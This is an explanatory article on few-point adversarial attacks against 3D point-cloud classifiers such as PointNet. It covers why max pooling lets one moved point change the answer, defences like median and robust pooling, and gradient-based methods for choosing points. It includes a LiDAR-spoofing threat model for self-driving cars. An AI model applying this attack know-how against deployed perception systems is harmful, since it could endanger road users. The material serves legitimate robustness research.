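# Attacks that move a few points to fool 3D point-cloud classifiers, and how many points they need

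## What is a point-cloud classifier, and what counts as attacking a few of its points?

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates that represents the surface of an object or scene. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes such a set as input and returns the name of the object, such as "chair" or "car". Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, so robots, drones and self-driving cars often use them. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, showed that deliberately shifting the points can make a classifier return the wrong name. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs*, reported that shifting one point out of 1,024 is sometimes enough.

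The scanner behind most of the worry is LiDAR (light detection and ranging), the laser unit that many self-driving cars carry on the roof. It fires short pulses of light in known directions and times the echoes. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the surface it bounced off is 30 metres away. From that distance r, the beam's horizontal angle θ and its vertical angle φ, the sensor computes a position:

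$$x = r\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\quad y = r\cos\varphi\sin\theta,\quad z = r\sin\varphi$$

A full sweep yields many thousands of such positions, which together form the point cloud. The list doesn't record which object each point belongs to, and its order carries no information either. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires a network to give the same answer for all N! orderings of its N points. The points are also unevenly spaced. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) lists perspective, distance from the sensor and motion among the causes. A distant car may return only a handful of points where a nearby one returns hundreds.

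Point clouds are used for several tasks, and an attack that works on one may not work on another. In classification, the input is a single object that a person or an earlier program has already separated from its surroundings, and the output is one score per class. In segmentation, the network labels every point. For n points and m possible labels, it returns n × m scores. Qi's PointNet team tested this on scans of 271 rooms, which they split into blocks one metre square, with 13 labels such as chair, floor and wall. Moving a few points in a room can make some labels wrong and leave the rest unchanged, so an attack on segmentation can partly succeed.

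A self-driving car needs a detector, which takes a scan of the whole street and returns a box around each vehicle or pedestrian, with a position, size and class. An attacker might make a detector miss a real car or report one on an empty road. A classifier cannot make these errors because it always receives exactly one object and always assigns it a class. Most few-point experiments nevertheless measure classification, using objects that were not scanned by a car.

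### The test objects

The standard collection is ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models of mostly man-made things in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ModelNet10 is a smaller version with ten categories, 3,991 training objects and 908 test objects. Researchers compute the point clouds from these models instead of scanning real objects. In the PointNet paper, Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points evenly over the surface of each model and rescaled them to fit a sphere of radius 1, and most later researchers did the same. One point is therefore about 0.1 per cent of an object's points, and a distance of 0.5 is half the sphere's radius.

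These clouds are cleaner and more complete than LiDAR scans. They cover the back and underside of the object as well as the front, their density is even, and they contain no noise except what researchers add. During training, the PointNet team rotated each object about its vertical axis and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the position of every point. This exposes the network to small errors throughout the cloud, but not to a single point far out of place.

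ScanObjectNN is more realistic. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, describe it as 15,000 objects from real indoor scans, many of them partly hidden or incomplete, in five variants. They used the variant that leaves some background points around each object. The objects are indoor furniture rather than traffic, but an attack that works on both collections doesn't depend on CAD models being clean.

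Distances are hard to compare across papers that scale objects differently. Kim's team fitted the ModelNet40 objects into a unit cube, whereas Xiang's team used a unit ball, so the same reported distance can mean different displacements relative to the object.

### The networks under attack

PointNet is the oldest of the usual targets and the simplest. It computes

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i}\, h(x_i)\Big)$$

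where h is a small network that turns each point, separately, into a list of features. Max pooling then keeps, for each feature, the largest value that any point gives, and γ converts the surviving values into class scores. The points that supply those largest values are the critical points. With 1,024 points per object PointNet names 89.2 per cent of the ModelNet40 test objects correctly.

PointNet applies h to each point separately, so it doesn't directly capture which points are near each other. Qi and colleagues built PointNet++ to capture this. The network picks well-spread centre points, gathers the neighbours within a set radius of each, runs a small PointNet on every group, and repeats the process on the resulting smaller set of points. Accuracy on the same input rises to 90.7 per cent.

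*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the point and its offsets to them. After every layer, DGCNN chooses the neighbours again by similarity of features rather than distance in space, so points on opposite wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours.

The attacks of 2018 to 2020 mostly target PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. Later experiments add newer designs:

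- PointMLP goes back to plain ingredients. As *KAN or MLP?* (2025) describes it, the network thins out the cloud in stages, centres and rescales the features of each local group, and passes them through small fully connected networks with shortcut connections.
- Point Transformer uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to decide how much weight each neighbour of a point receives.
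- Mamba3D treats groups of points as a sequence and carries a compact running state from one group to the next. Such networks go by the name of state space models, and *Point Cloud Mamba* (2024) applies the same family to point clouds.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, a survey by Naderi and Bajić (2023), sorts the alterations into shifting, adding and dropping points. Attackers usually also want a person to still recognise the object. Xiang's team ruled out dropping points so that the cloud would still cover the object's surface. Zhao and colleagues ruled out both adding and dropping, partly because a defender who expects 1,024 points could reject a cloud with more.

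An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, which is harder because, with 40 categories, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 39. The difficulty also depends on how the target is chosen. Naderi and Bajić note that some researchers choose the wrong class the network already considers most likely, while others choose one at random. Making a classifier mistake a motorcycle for a bicycle is easier, and less dangerous, than making it mistake a motorcycle for a bathtub.

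Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the network's parameters and gradients to calculate which way to move each point to increase the network's error. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits clouds and gets back only the class probabilities. In a hard-label attack, the attacker gets back only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered cloud on one network and uses it unchanged on another, so preparing the attack requires no access to the target.

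Papers use these names inconsistently. Zhao's team call their score-based variant decision-based in the abstract, grey-box in the text and black-box in a table caption, while many other researchers reserve "decision-based" for hard-label attacks. Naderi and Bajić admit that the boundaries between white, grey and black are not crisp. It is safer to classify an attack by what the attacker gets to see.

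The point budget is the number of points an attacker may change. It limits the ℓ₀ norm of the change, which counts altered points, but not the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest single change. A nudge attack (Zhao's term) moves only a few existing points, but typically lets them move farther than a dense attack does. A dense attack moves all or nearly all of the points, usually by small distances.

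Researchers also reach their point counts in two ways. Zhao's team set a budget in advance, such as 1, 10 or 150 points, and measure how often the attack works. Kim and colleagues have the algorithm search for a small set of points on each object and report the average set size. If that average is 36, a fixed budget of 36 points might not give the same result, since some objects may have needed far more.

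Two percentages describe the outcome. The success rate is the share of attacked clouds whose predicted class changes as the attacker wants, and adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly. They need not add up to 100. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 clouds, and an untargeted attack changes 22 of its correct answers to wrong ones and 3 of its wrong answers to other wrong ones. The success rate is 25 per cent and the adversarial accuracy is 68 per cent. With targeted attacks, the sum can fall much further below 100. If the attacker wants a monitor to be classified as a chair and it is classified as a table, the attack has failed even though the classifier is wrong.

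### Two ways to measure the damage to a shape

Counting points leaves open how badly the cloud has changed. The two usual measures both start by finding, for every point in one cloud, the nearest point of the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps and the Chamfer distance is their average. For an original cloud P and an altered cloud P′, Kim's team write

$$D_H = \max\Big\{\max_{p\in P}\min_{q\in P'}\|p-q\|,\ \max_{q\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|q-p\|\Big\}$$

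$$D_C = \max\Big\{\tfrac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in P'}\|p-q\|,\ \tfrac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{q\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|q-p\|\Big\}$$

If an attack moves one point of a 1,024-point object until it is 0.8 units away from the object, the Hausdorff distance is 0.8. The Chamfer term averages over every point in the altered cloud, and the other 1,023 have not moved, so it is only 0.8 / 1,024, or about 0.0008. A dense attack that shifts every point by 0.0008 produces about the same Chamfer value. Nobody could see that change in the shape, but a point floating most of a radius away from a chair is hard to miss. Because averaging hides a lone outlier, a nudge attack with a very small Chamfer distance may still be conspicuous.

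The result also depends on the direction of measurement. The stray point in the altered cloud is 0.8 from the nearest original point. When distances are measured from the original cloud instead, the only change is at the point's old position, where the nearest remaining neighbours are typically a few hundredths of a unit away. Kim's formulas therefore take the larger of the two directions.

Other papers use the same names for different formulas. Xiang and colleagues square the distances and measure only from the altered cloud to the original. Naderi and Bajić square them too, and for Chamfer they add up both directions without dividing by the number of points, though they mention averaging as an option. The single stray point then gets quite different scores:

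| Convention | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: plain distances, averaged | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Xiang and colleagues: squared distances, averaged | 0.64 | 0.0006 |
| Naderi and Bajić: squared distances, summed | 0.64 | slightly over 0.64 |

The survey's Hausdorff value follows its verbal description, not the formula printed beside it. That formula measures distance from the original cloud to the altered one, so it would capture only the gap left by the moved points.

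### From every point to one point

Xiang's team ran targeted white-box attacks on PointNet. They took 25 test objects from each of ten ModelNet40 classes and tried to get each object misclassified as each of the other nine classes, for 2,250 attempts in all. In the basic version, the algorithm could shift all 1,024 points, and every attempt succeeded. When Kim's team later reran this attack in untargeted form, it moved 967 of the 1,024 points on average. Most of those moves must have been tiny, since the Chamfer distance was under 0.0002 while the Hausdorff distance was above 0.02. The number of "moved" points therefore depends partly on how large a shift must be to count.

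Besides dense attacks, the 2018 paper by Xiang's team tested attacks that left the object's original points unchanged and added new ones near its surface. These added about 50 to 90 points on average, not counting any that ended up within 0.01 of an original point. Another version placed one to three miniature aeroplanes around the object to imitate small drones hovering beside it. The team did not try to minimise the number of points, because a count changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient for an optimiser to follow. They reported it afterwards as an extra statistic. In 2019, Yang and colleagues took a different approach to using fewer points, with one attack that added 100 and another that removed 200.

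Work on images suggested that an attack could change much less of the input. Su, Vargas and Sakurai had shown that changing a single pixel can alter an image classifier's answer. Their attack used an evolutionary search that relied only on the classifier's class probabilities, and Zhao's team put its success rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at around 16 per cent. In one respect, a point gives an attacker more freedom than a pixel, because the attacker can move a point anywhere in space but can only change a pixel's colour within a fixed range.

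In August 2020 Kim's team described an algorithm that searches for an altered cloud the network misclassifies, while penalising both the number of points changed and the distance from the original cloud. A yes-or-no choice about whether to change each point has no gradient, so they replaced it with a number between 0 and 1, which gradients can adjust. The attack is untargeted and can either move points or add them. It typically needed about 4 per cent of the cloud to fool PointNet.

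Zhao, Shumailov, Mullins and Anderson, all at Cambridge, published the nudge attacks that November. They had in mind a different attacker, one who spoofs a car's LiDAR by making it report points that don't correspond to real surfaces, and whose equipment can place only a limited number of them. They reckoned that inserting N points takes N lasers or mirror systems, all aimed and timed together. They also suggested cheaper methods, such as sticking small reflective objects near the target or slightly moving something beside it. For this attacker, using few points matters more than keeping the changes neat. The published algorithm has no upper limit on how far a chosen point may move, and no equivalent of Kim's penalty on distance.

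The team explains the name with an analogy. Nudging a shooter's elbow just before the shot will probably make the bullet miss, but making it hit a different target of your choice takes more strength or skill. Similarly, untargeted attacks generally did better than targeted ones in the team's results. The team ran its experiments only on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and a set of indoor room scans, and edited stored coordinates rather than firing a laser at a sensor.

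## Why can one point out of a thousand change the answer?

Moving one point in 1,024 leaves 99.9 per cent of the cloud in place, but it can still change PointNet's answer. This is because the layers that pick the class receive only a short summary of the cloud, and one point can change much of that summary.

In the version of PointNet that Qi and colleagues describe, the network h computes each point's features with five layers, of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units. A cloud of 1,024 points becomes a table with a row for each point and a column for each of the 1,024 features. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each column, which reduces about a million numbers to 1,024. Fully connected layers of 512 and 256 units then turn those into class scores.

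### Critical points

A toy cloud with four points and three features shows what max pooling discards:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Point B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Point C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Point D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Kept by max pooling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A, B and C are the critical points because each supplies one of the largest values. D supplies none, so deleting it leaves the input to the final layers, and therefore the scores, unchanged. Moving D also leaves them unchanged, as long as its three new values are no higher than 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively.

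Qi and colleagues proved the general version. Every cloud S has a critical set C and a larger set N, the upper-bound shape, such that for any cloud T

$$C \subseteq T \subseteq N \;\Rightarrow\; f(T) = f(S), \qquad |C| \le K$$

where K is the number of pooled features. To draw N, they ran positions throughout a cube around the object through h and kept those where no feature exceeded the pooled value. In their pictures the critical points trace a rough skeleton of the object. The limit on the size of C is looser than it looks, since K is 1,024 and so is the usual number of points. The theorem alone would allow every point to be critical.

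The team offered this as an explanation of why PointNet is robust, and it works well for missing points. When they removed half the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which to remove. In the toy cloud, deleting B lowers feature 2 only from 0.8 to 0.7, because C has the next-highest value. A densely sampled surface usually has a point like C, with a value almost as high, because neighbouring points have similar coordinates and therefore similar features.

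Moving a point is different. If point i moves to a new position x′, feature k of the summary becomes

$$u_k' = \max\Big\{\max_{j\neq i} h_k(x_j),\; h_k(x')\Big\}$$

The first term keeps the feature from falling below the runner-up, but there is no matching upper limit. If h gives 3.0 for feature 2 at the new position, that feature of the summary is at least 3.0 wherever the other points are, and the same point can take over many other features at once. The theorem does not cover this case because the point has left the upper-bound shape. When Qi's team tested PointNet with randomly scattered stray points, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent even with a fifth of the cloud made up of them, but those networks had been trained on clouds with stray points.

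In the full PointNet, a point can also affect the answer through two small alignment networks. Before pooling, each network computes a matrix from the whole cloud. PointNet multiplies every point by the first matrix and every point's intermediate features by the second. The network that aligns the input also uses max pooling, so a single point can change its matrix and thereby alter all 1,024 rows of the table.

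### The largest value, the average and the middle value

Suppose one feature's values across a cloud of 1,024 points are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. An attacker then moves one point so that its value jumps from 0.2 to 5.

| Pooling | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.9 | 5.0 | +4.1 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.455 | +0.005 |
| Median | 0.450 | 0.451 | +0.001 |
| Sum | 461 | 466 | +4.8, or about 1 per cent |

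The attack raised the maximum by 4.1. To raise the average by the same amount, the point's value would have to rise by about 4,200. The median would hardly change, because once the value is past the middle of the ranking, raising it from 5 to 5,000 has no effect.

Tan and Kotthaus (2023), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, tested whether this matters in a real network. They replaced PointNet's last pooling layer with each of these four operations and ran the same untargeted white-box attack on each version, using ModelNet40 test objects that the network had classified correctly. The attack moves only the point that contributes most to the predicted class, with no penalty for how far it moves.

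| Pooling | Clean accuracy | One-point success rate | Gini coefficient | Points supporting the prediction | Average Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 87.1% | 98.7% | 0.91 | 397 | 0.86 |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 0.53 | 719 | 2.96 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 0.49 | 868 | 2.53 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 0.57 | 548 | 0.10 |

The networks that resist attack better are less accurate on clean objects, but they lose much less accuracy there than they gain under attack. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives a rough accuracy under attack of 1 per cent for max pooling, 46 for average, 64 for sum and 74 for median, which has the lowest clean accuracy of the four.

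Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a network is fragile when its prediction rests on few points. They measured this by estimating how much each point contributes to the prediction and computing the Gini coefficient of the contributions, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. It is 0 when all points contribute equally and close to 1 when one point contributes everything. If m of the 1,024 points contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − m/1,024. A coefficient of 0.91 therefore corresponds to about 92 contributing points, and 0.49 to about 520.

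Max, average and sum pooling fit the suggestion, since the success rate falls as the points' contributions become more equal. Median pooling is an exception, because it has a higher Gini coefficient than average pooling and fewer points support its predictions, so it ought to be easier to fool, yet the attack almost never works. Tan and Kotthaus attribute this to the median's insensitivity to extreme values. The arithmetic supports them, since wherever an attacker puts one point, the median of each feature can move only about one place up or down the ranking. How far one point can move the pooled value matters most, and a Gini coefficient measured on the unaltered cloud doesn't capture that.

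The gap between average and sum pooling is harder to explain. Every cloud has 1,024 points, so the sum is always 1,024 times the average, and the next layer could cancel that factor with smaller weights. Since both networks can compute the same functions, the difference between 44.8 and 16.7 per cent must come from how training went or how well the attack's settings suited each network. It would be unwise to treat sum pooling as safer in itself.

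### Median pooling fails against dense attacks

Tan and Kotthaus took the idea of swapping the pooling layer from *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020), which had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about median pooling. Sun and colleagues used dense attacks, with shifts of up to 0.05 per point in clouds whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. They also used adversarial training, which means attacking the training objects and teaching the network to classify the altered versions correctly. On ModelNet40, PointNet's accuracy under attack was then 16.1 per cent with max pooling, 25.1 with sum and only 7.5 with median.

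The two results are compatible. A median ignores a few extreme values, but if an attacker shifts all 1,024 points slightly, the median shifts too. Sun and colleagues found a second reason in the training. Gradient-based attacks need many more steps to make progress against median pooling, and the attack used in training ran for only seven. The network was therefore trained on weak examples, while the final test used a much stronger 200-step attack. Consistent with this, the median version had the highest accuracy of the three on clean objects, 84.6 per cent.

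Max pooling also causes a problem in training, because the gradient for each feature flows back only to the point that supplied the maximum. The other 1,023 points contribute nothing to what the network learns from that feature. Sum pooling spreads the gradient evenly but gives every point the same weight, including those the attack has corrupted. Versions that learn a weight for each point, as attention does, performed about as well as the plain sum, at 22 to 25 per cent.

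Sun's team got better results by sorting each feature's values from largest to smallest and letting the network learn how to combine them. Max pooling is the special case that puts all the weight on the largest value. Two existing sorting designs reached about 30 per cent. The team's own design, DeepSym, passes the sorted values through several learned layers and reached 33.6 per cent. With a more computationally demanding form of adversarial training, DeepSym reached 47.0 per cent, compared with 18.5 for max pooling. These figures are for dense attacks, so they don't establish that sorting stops an attack on one point. If the network learns to rely on the largest value, one extreme value still gets through.

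### Pooling designed to ignore outliers

Other researchers borrowed from robust statistics, which deals with data containing gross errors. An early example, *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019), replaces the maximum with the value that minimizes a total penalty for its distances from all the points' values. A squared penalty gives the ordinary average. A Huber penalty grows more slowly for distant values, so they affect the result less. The Welsch and truncated quadratic penalties level off, so a value that is far enough away has almost no effect.

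Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode*, looked for the most crowded value instead. Their fastest version puts each feature's values into a histogram and returns the fullest bin. They reported that it ran about 150 times faster than pooling with the Welsch or truncated quadratic penalty. In their tests on PointNet, max pooling was the most sensitive to outliers, but neither the average nor the median removed the damage. This is consistent with the 0.9 per cent that Tan and Kotthaus measured, because Tan and Kotthaus moved a single point, while Mukhaimar's team made half of the cloud outliers, which is where a median breaks down.

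Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness to Noise Corruption for Point Cloud Recognition via Spatial Sorting*, dropped the requirement that pooling ignore the order of the points. Their module, Set-Mixer, sorts points by position, for example along the vertical axis, and a small network then combines the whole sorted list. Replacing max pooling with Set-Mixer made PointNet++ markedly more accurate on noisy clouds. They also argue that attention doesn't solve the problem, because one noisy point can distort the weights that attention computes.

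The outliers and noise in these experiments were random, but an attacker can target the weaknesses of a particular design. The histogram has an obvious weakness when two bins hold almost the same number of values. Moving a single point from one bin to the other can change which is fuller, and the pooled value then jumps to the fuller bin. Experiments are needed to determine whether enough features are this nearly tied for one point to change the class.

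Max pooling is still used mainly because it is accurate on clean data. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, it reached 87.1 per cent accuracy, while average pooling reached 83.8 per cent. *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023) notes that why it does better is unclear.

### Neighbours can spread a point's influence or dilute it

Moving a point in PointNet changes only that point's row of the table, apart from the effect of the alignment networks, but in DGCNN and PointNet++ it can also change other points' rows. *Verifiability and Predictability* (2019) describes how such networks usually keep the largest value of each feature within each group of neighbours. This means max pooling acts many times inside the network before it acts on the whole cloud.

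Suppose each point in DGCNN is linked to its 20 nearest neighbours. On average, each point also appears in 20 other points' neighbour lists. If an attacker moves one point away, around 20 lists may change besides its own, as other points replace it with a new neighbour. Because DGCNN recomputes these links after every layer, the change can affect points elsewhere on the object. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) also notes that even small shifts can alter which points the graph connects.

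PointNet++ has a different weakness. As *PAPooling* (2021) explains, networks of this kind commonly choose their group centres by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. This covers the object evenly, but it makes a point floating well away from the surface almost certain to become a centre. That point may then be the only one in its group, with no neighbours to offset its effect.

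Grouping can also help the defender. Tan and Kotthaus argue that it spreads the evidence for a class among adjacent points, so a modest shift of one point has little effect on the cluster. In their experiments, clouds that fooled PointNet seldom fooled PointNet++ or DGCNN. When they attacked PointNet++ directly, they still succeeded on 99.1 per cent of objects, but the average Hausdorff distance was about 16, compared with 0.86 for PointNet. This fits their argument, since the point had to move many times the object's radius away to have the same effect. Other measurements conflict on whether grouping makes DGCNN easier or harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues fooled DGCNN with one point more often than they fooled PointNet, while Kim and colleagues needed about three times as many points to fool DGCNN as to fool PointNet.

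### Do attacks pick the critical points?

Kim and colleagues searched for a small set of points to attack on PointNet and checked which ones the search selected. The search starts from a random selection and does not explicitly favour critical points. About 50 per cent of the points it chose were critical, and 80 per cent were critical or among the five nearest points to a critical one.

How strong this evidence is depends on how many critical points a cloud has. If they made up a tenth of the cloud and were scattered at random, a randomly chosen point would be one 10 per cent of the time, and would be on or near one nearly half the time. If they made up 30 per cent, a randomly chosen point would be on or near one almost 90 per cent of the time, so the 80 per cent figure would be weak evidence. The 50 per cent of exact matches is better evidence.

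Some overlap follows from the way max pooling handles gradients. In the basic PointNet, a point that supplies no maximum has a gradient of exactly zero, because moving it slightly doesn't change the pooled output. A gradient-based search therefore has no direction in which to move it. Once the attack has moved a critical point, a neighbour may take over its maximum and start to receive a gradient, which probably explains many of the near misses. Any point can supply new maxima if it is moved far enough outside the upper-bound shape, but the gradient at its starting position doesn't show this.

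Starting the search from the critical points somewhat reduces the number of points an attack needs. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, Kim's team needed 29 points on average when the search started from the critical points, 37 when it started from random points and 60 when it started from all points. The success rates were 88, 90 and 91 per cent, respectively.

Membership of the critical set is still a poor guide, on its own, to which points will change the answer. When Kim's team moved points from PointNet's critical set without using their own optimisation, they fooled it on only 19 per cent of ModelNet40 objects and moved 50 points on average. Their full method fooled it on 89 per cent and moved an average of 36. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018) reports a similar result for deleting points. The best strategy based on the critical set, repeatedly removing the points that supplied the most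 maxima, did less damage than removing points by their estimated effect on the network's error. A point that supplies only a few maxima can affect the answer more than one that supplies dozens, because the final layers may barely use those dozens for the class in question.

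## How does an attacker who can read the gradients choose and move the points?

When engineers train a classifier, they compute how its error changes with each weight and adjust the weights to reduce the error. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead computes how the error changes with each coordinate of the cloud. For 1,024 points this gives 3,072 numbers, three per point. Each point's three numbers form an arrow that gives the direction in which a small move raises the error fastest, and the arrow's length shows how fast.

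In a dense attack, the attacker can move every point a little way along its arrow. With a small point budget, the attacker also has to choose which points to move. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten points out of 1,024, too many to try, and the arrows are an unreliable guide. They are accurate only for small moves, but an attacker with few points often has to move them far. Each arrow is also calculated as if the other points stay still, so it doesn't show how several moves combine. Published attacks differ mainly in how they deal with these problems.

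### Running a dense attack to find the points

Zhao and colleagues choose points by running a dense attack and keeping only the information about which points it moved most. Let x be the cloud, y its correct class, θ the network's weights and J the loss, which measures the network's error. Starting from x, the attack repeats this step n times:

$$x_\delta \leftarrow x_\delta + \nabla_{x_\delta} J(\theta, x_\delta, y)$$

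It then compares x_δ with x and keeps the p largest changes, where p is the point budget. A mask m records the choice, with 1 for what the attack may move and 0 for everything else. All points then return to their original positions, and the attack takes n steps of a different kind:

$$x_\delta \leftarrow x_\delta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_\delta} J(\theta, x_\delta, y)\big)\cdot m$$

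The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so a coordinate under the mask moves by exactly ε at each step, however steep the loss is, unless its gradient is zero. For a targeted attack, the team replaces y with the target class and the plus signs with minus signs, so that each step lowers the loss for that class.

The nudge attack's rule for moving points resembles projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers, but omits the projection step. That step pulls the altered input back whenever it moves more than a set distance from the original.

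The printed pseudocode produces a different mask from the one described in the text. In the text, the threshold λ applies to the size of the change, |x_δ − x|. The pseudocode computes λ from the changes but then compares it with the position, selecting every coordinate where x_δ ≥ λ. If λ is 0.4, a coordinate that the first pass moved from −0.2 to −0.7 should be selected because it changed by 0.5, but the pseudocode omits it because −0.7 is below 0.4. The pseudocode also selects a coordinate that stayed at 0.8. The mask would then depend mostly on where a point lies relative to the axes, and it could contain far more points than the budget allows. The team presumably ran the version in the text.

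The pseudocode also doesn't make clear whether p counts points or coordinates. It treats the cloud as a list of d numbers, so the p largest changes could be changes to p coordinates. In that case, a one-point attack could shift its point along only one axis.

Even in the intended version, the ranking comes from an attack that moves all the points together, and the point that moves farthest isn't necessarily the one that does the most damage when moved alone. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the ranking also depends heavily on the later steps. The gradient of that loss is proportional to the probability the network gives to wrong classes, so if the network gives the right class a probability of 99.9 per cent, the gradient starts out very small. It grows as the network's answer begins to change, and most of the accumulated movement may come after the dense attack has already succeeded.

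The attack takes little compute by the standards of the field. Zhao's team used 500 steps for an untargeted one-point attack, or 1,000 gradient computations over the two passes. They chose n and ε by trying 54 combinations against PointNet on ModelNet10, then reused the best values for every other network and dataset.

### Charging a price for every point

Kim and colleagues made the number of points part of what the attack tries to minimise. Each point p_i has a switch a_i, equal to 1 if the attack moves it and 0 if not, and a displacement e_i, so its new position is p_i + a_i e_i. Writing F_i(P) for the probability of class i, they state the problem as

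$$\min_{a,E}\ \lambda_1\|a\|_0+\lambda_2 D(P,P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i F_i(P')\neq\arg\max_i F_i(P)$$

The first term counts the switches that are on, and the second measures how far the new cloud P′ is from the old one. λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for an extra point and for extra distance. The condition on the right requires the predicted class to change.

Gradients can't enforce a condition that is simply met or not met, so Kim's team replaced it with a third term:

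$$h(P')=\max\Big\{0,\ F_{i^*}(P')-\max_{i'\neq i^*}F_{i'}(P')\Big\}$$

Here i* is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class, "chair", a probability of 0.7 and its nearest rival, "stool", 0.2, then h is 0.5. As the two probabilities get closer, h shrinks, and it stays at zero once "stool" is more probable. The attack then gains nothing by making the network more confident in the wrong answer, and only the number of points and the distance still matter.

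The count is harder to replace. Minimising it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Gradients don't help either, because the count changes only in whole steps. If three switches are set to 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the count is 2, because two of them aren't zero. Lowering the middle one to 0.1 leaves the count at 2, and it drops to 1 only when that switch reaches exactly zero.

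Kim and colleagues therefore let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and replaced the count with the sum of the values, known as the ℓ₁ norm:

$$\min_{\hat a,E}\ \lambda_1\|\hat a\|_1+\lambda_2 D(P,P')+h(P'),\qquad \hat a\in[0,1]^N$$

In the example, the sum falls from 1.1 to 1.0 when the middle switch goes from 0.2 to 0.1. The slope is the same at every value, so the sum pulls a switch at 0.01 towards zero as strongly as one at 0.9. Squaring the values would not work as well, because the pull would weaken as a switch approached zero and leave many switches slightly on.

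The attack first sets each switch a_i randomly to 0.0001 or 0.9999. It avoids exact zeros because the switch multiplies the displacement e_i, so the gradient for e_i contains a_i as a factor, and with the switch at zero the displacement would never begin to change. After 250 steps, the attack turns off every switch that has reached exactly zero and turns every other switch fully on.

Because each switch is multiplied by a displacement, the optimiser can also reduce the sum of the switches without moving fewer points. If it lowers a switch from 1 to 0.5 and doubles the displacement, the point ends up in the same place but adds half as much to the sum. When the attack finally sets that switch back to 1, the point moves twice as far as it did during the search.

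The chosen weights are another reason to doubt that the formula should be taken literally. With λ₁ at 0.15, seven fully selected points add 1.05 to the total being minimized, while h never exceeds 1. If the switches stay near 1, leaving the cloud unchanged gives a lower total than any successful attack that moves seven or more points. Yet the attack moved 36 points on average and usually succeeded, so either the search stopped well short of the true minimum or many switches ended at small values. Smaller sets of points may exist than the ones this search found in 250 steps.

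Kim's team considered using the average displacement, the Chamfer distance or the Hausdorff distance as D. They noticed fewer stray points with Hausdorff than with Chamfer.

The same formula also covers attacks that add points. The attack copies some of the cloud's points, which at first changes neither distance, and then moves only the copies. Duplicates don't affect PointNet's maxima, so its output stays the same until a copy moves. On ModelNet40, this version needed 38 added points on average, close to the 36 needed when moving existing points. In DGCNN, a duplicate can take a place in nearby points' neighbour lists, so the copies may have some effect before they move.

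*Shape Prior Guided Attack* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) penalises changes to groups of points. It forms the groups by sliding a small block through the box that encloses the object, and the penalty grows with the total size of the change in each group. This tends to leave whole groups unchanged. A solver that splits the problem into simpler parts cut the time for an attack from about 24 seconds to 18. The attack changed less than 5 per cent of the points, or about 90 of 2,048 on PointNet. Shi and colleagues did not compare it with Kim's attack, whose code wasn't public.

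### Ranking points by their contribution to the answer

Tan and Kotthaus objected to both of the usual ways of finding important points. Checking which points supply the maxima in the pooling layer leaves out the later layers, which may not use most of the pooled features. Plain gradients can miss important points because of saturation. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input is irrelevant, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

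Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradient along a path. For an input x, a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information and a class score F, the contribution of coordinate i is

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

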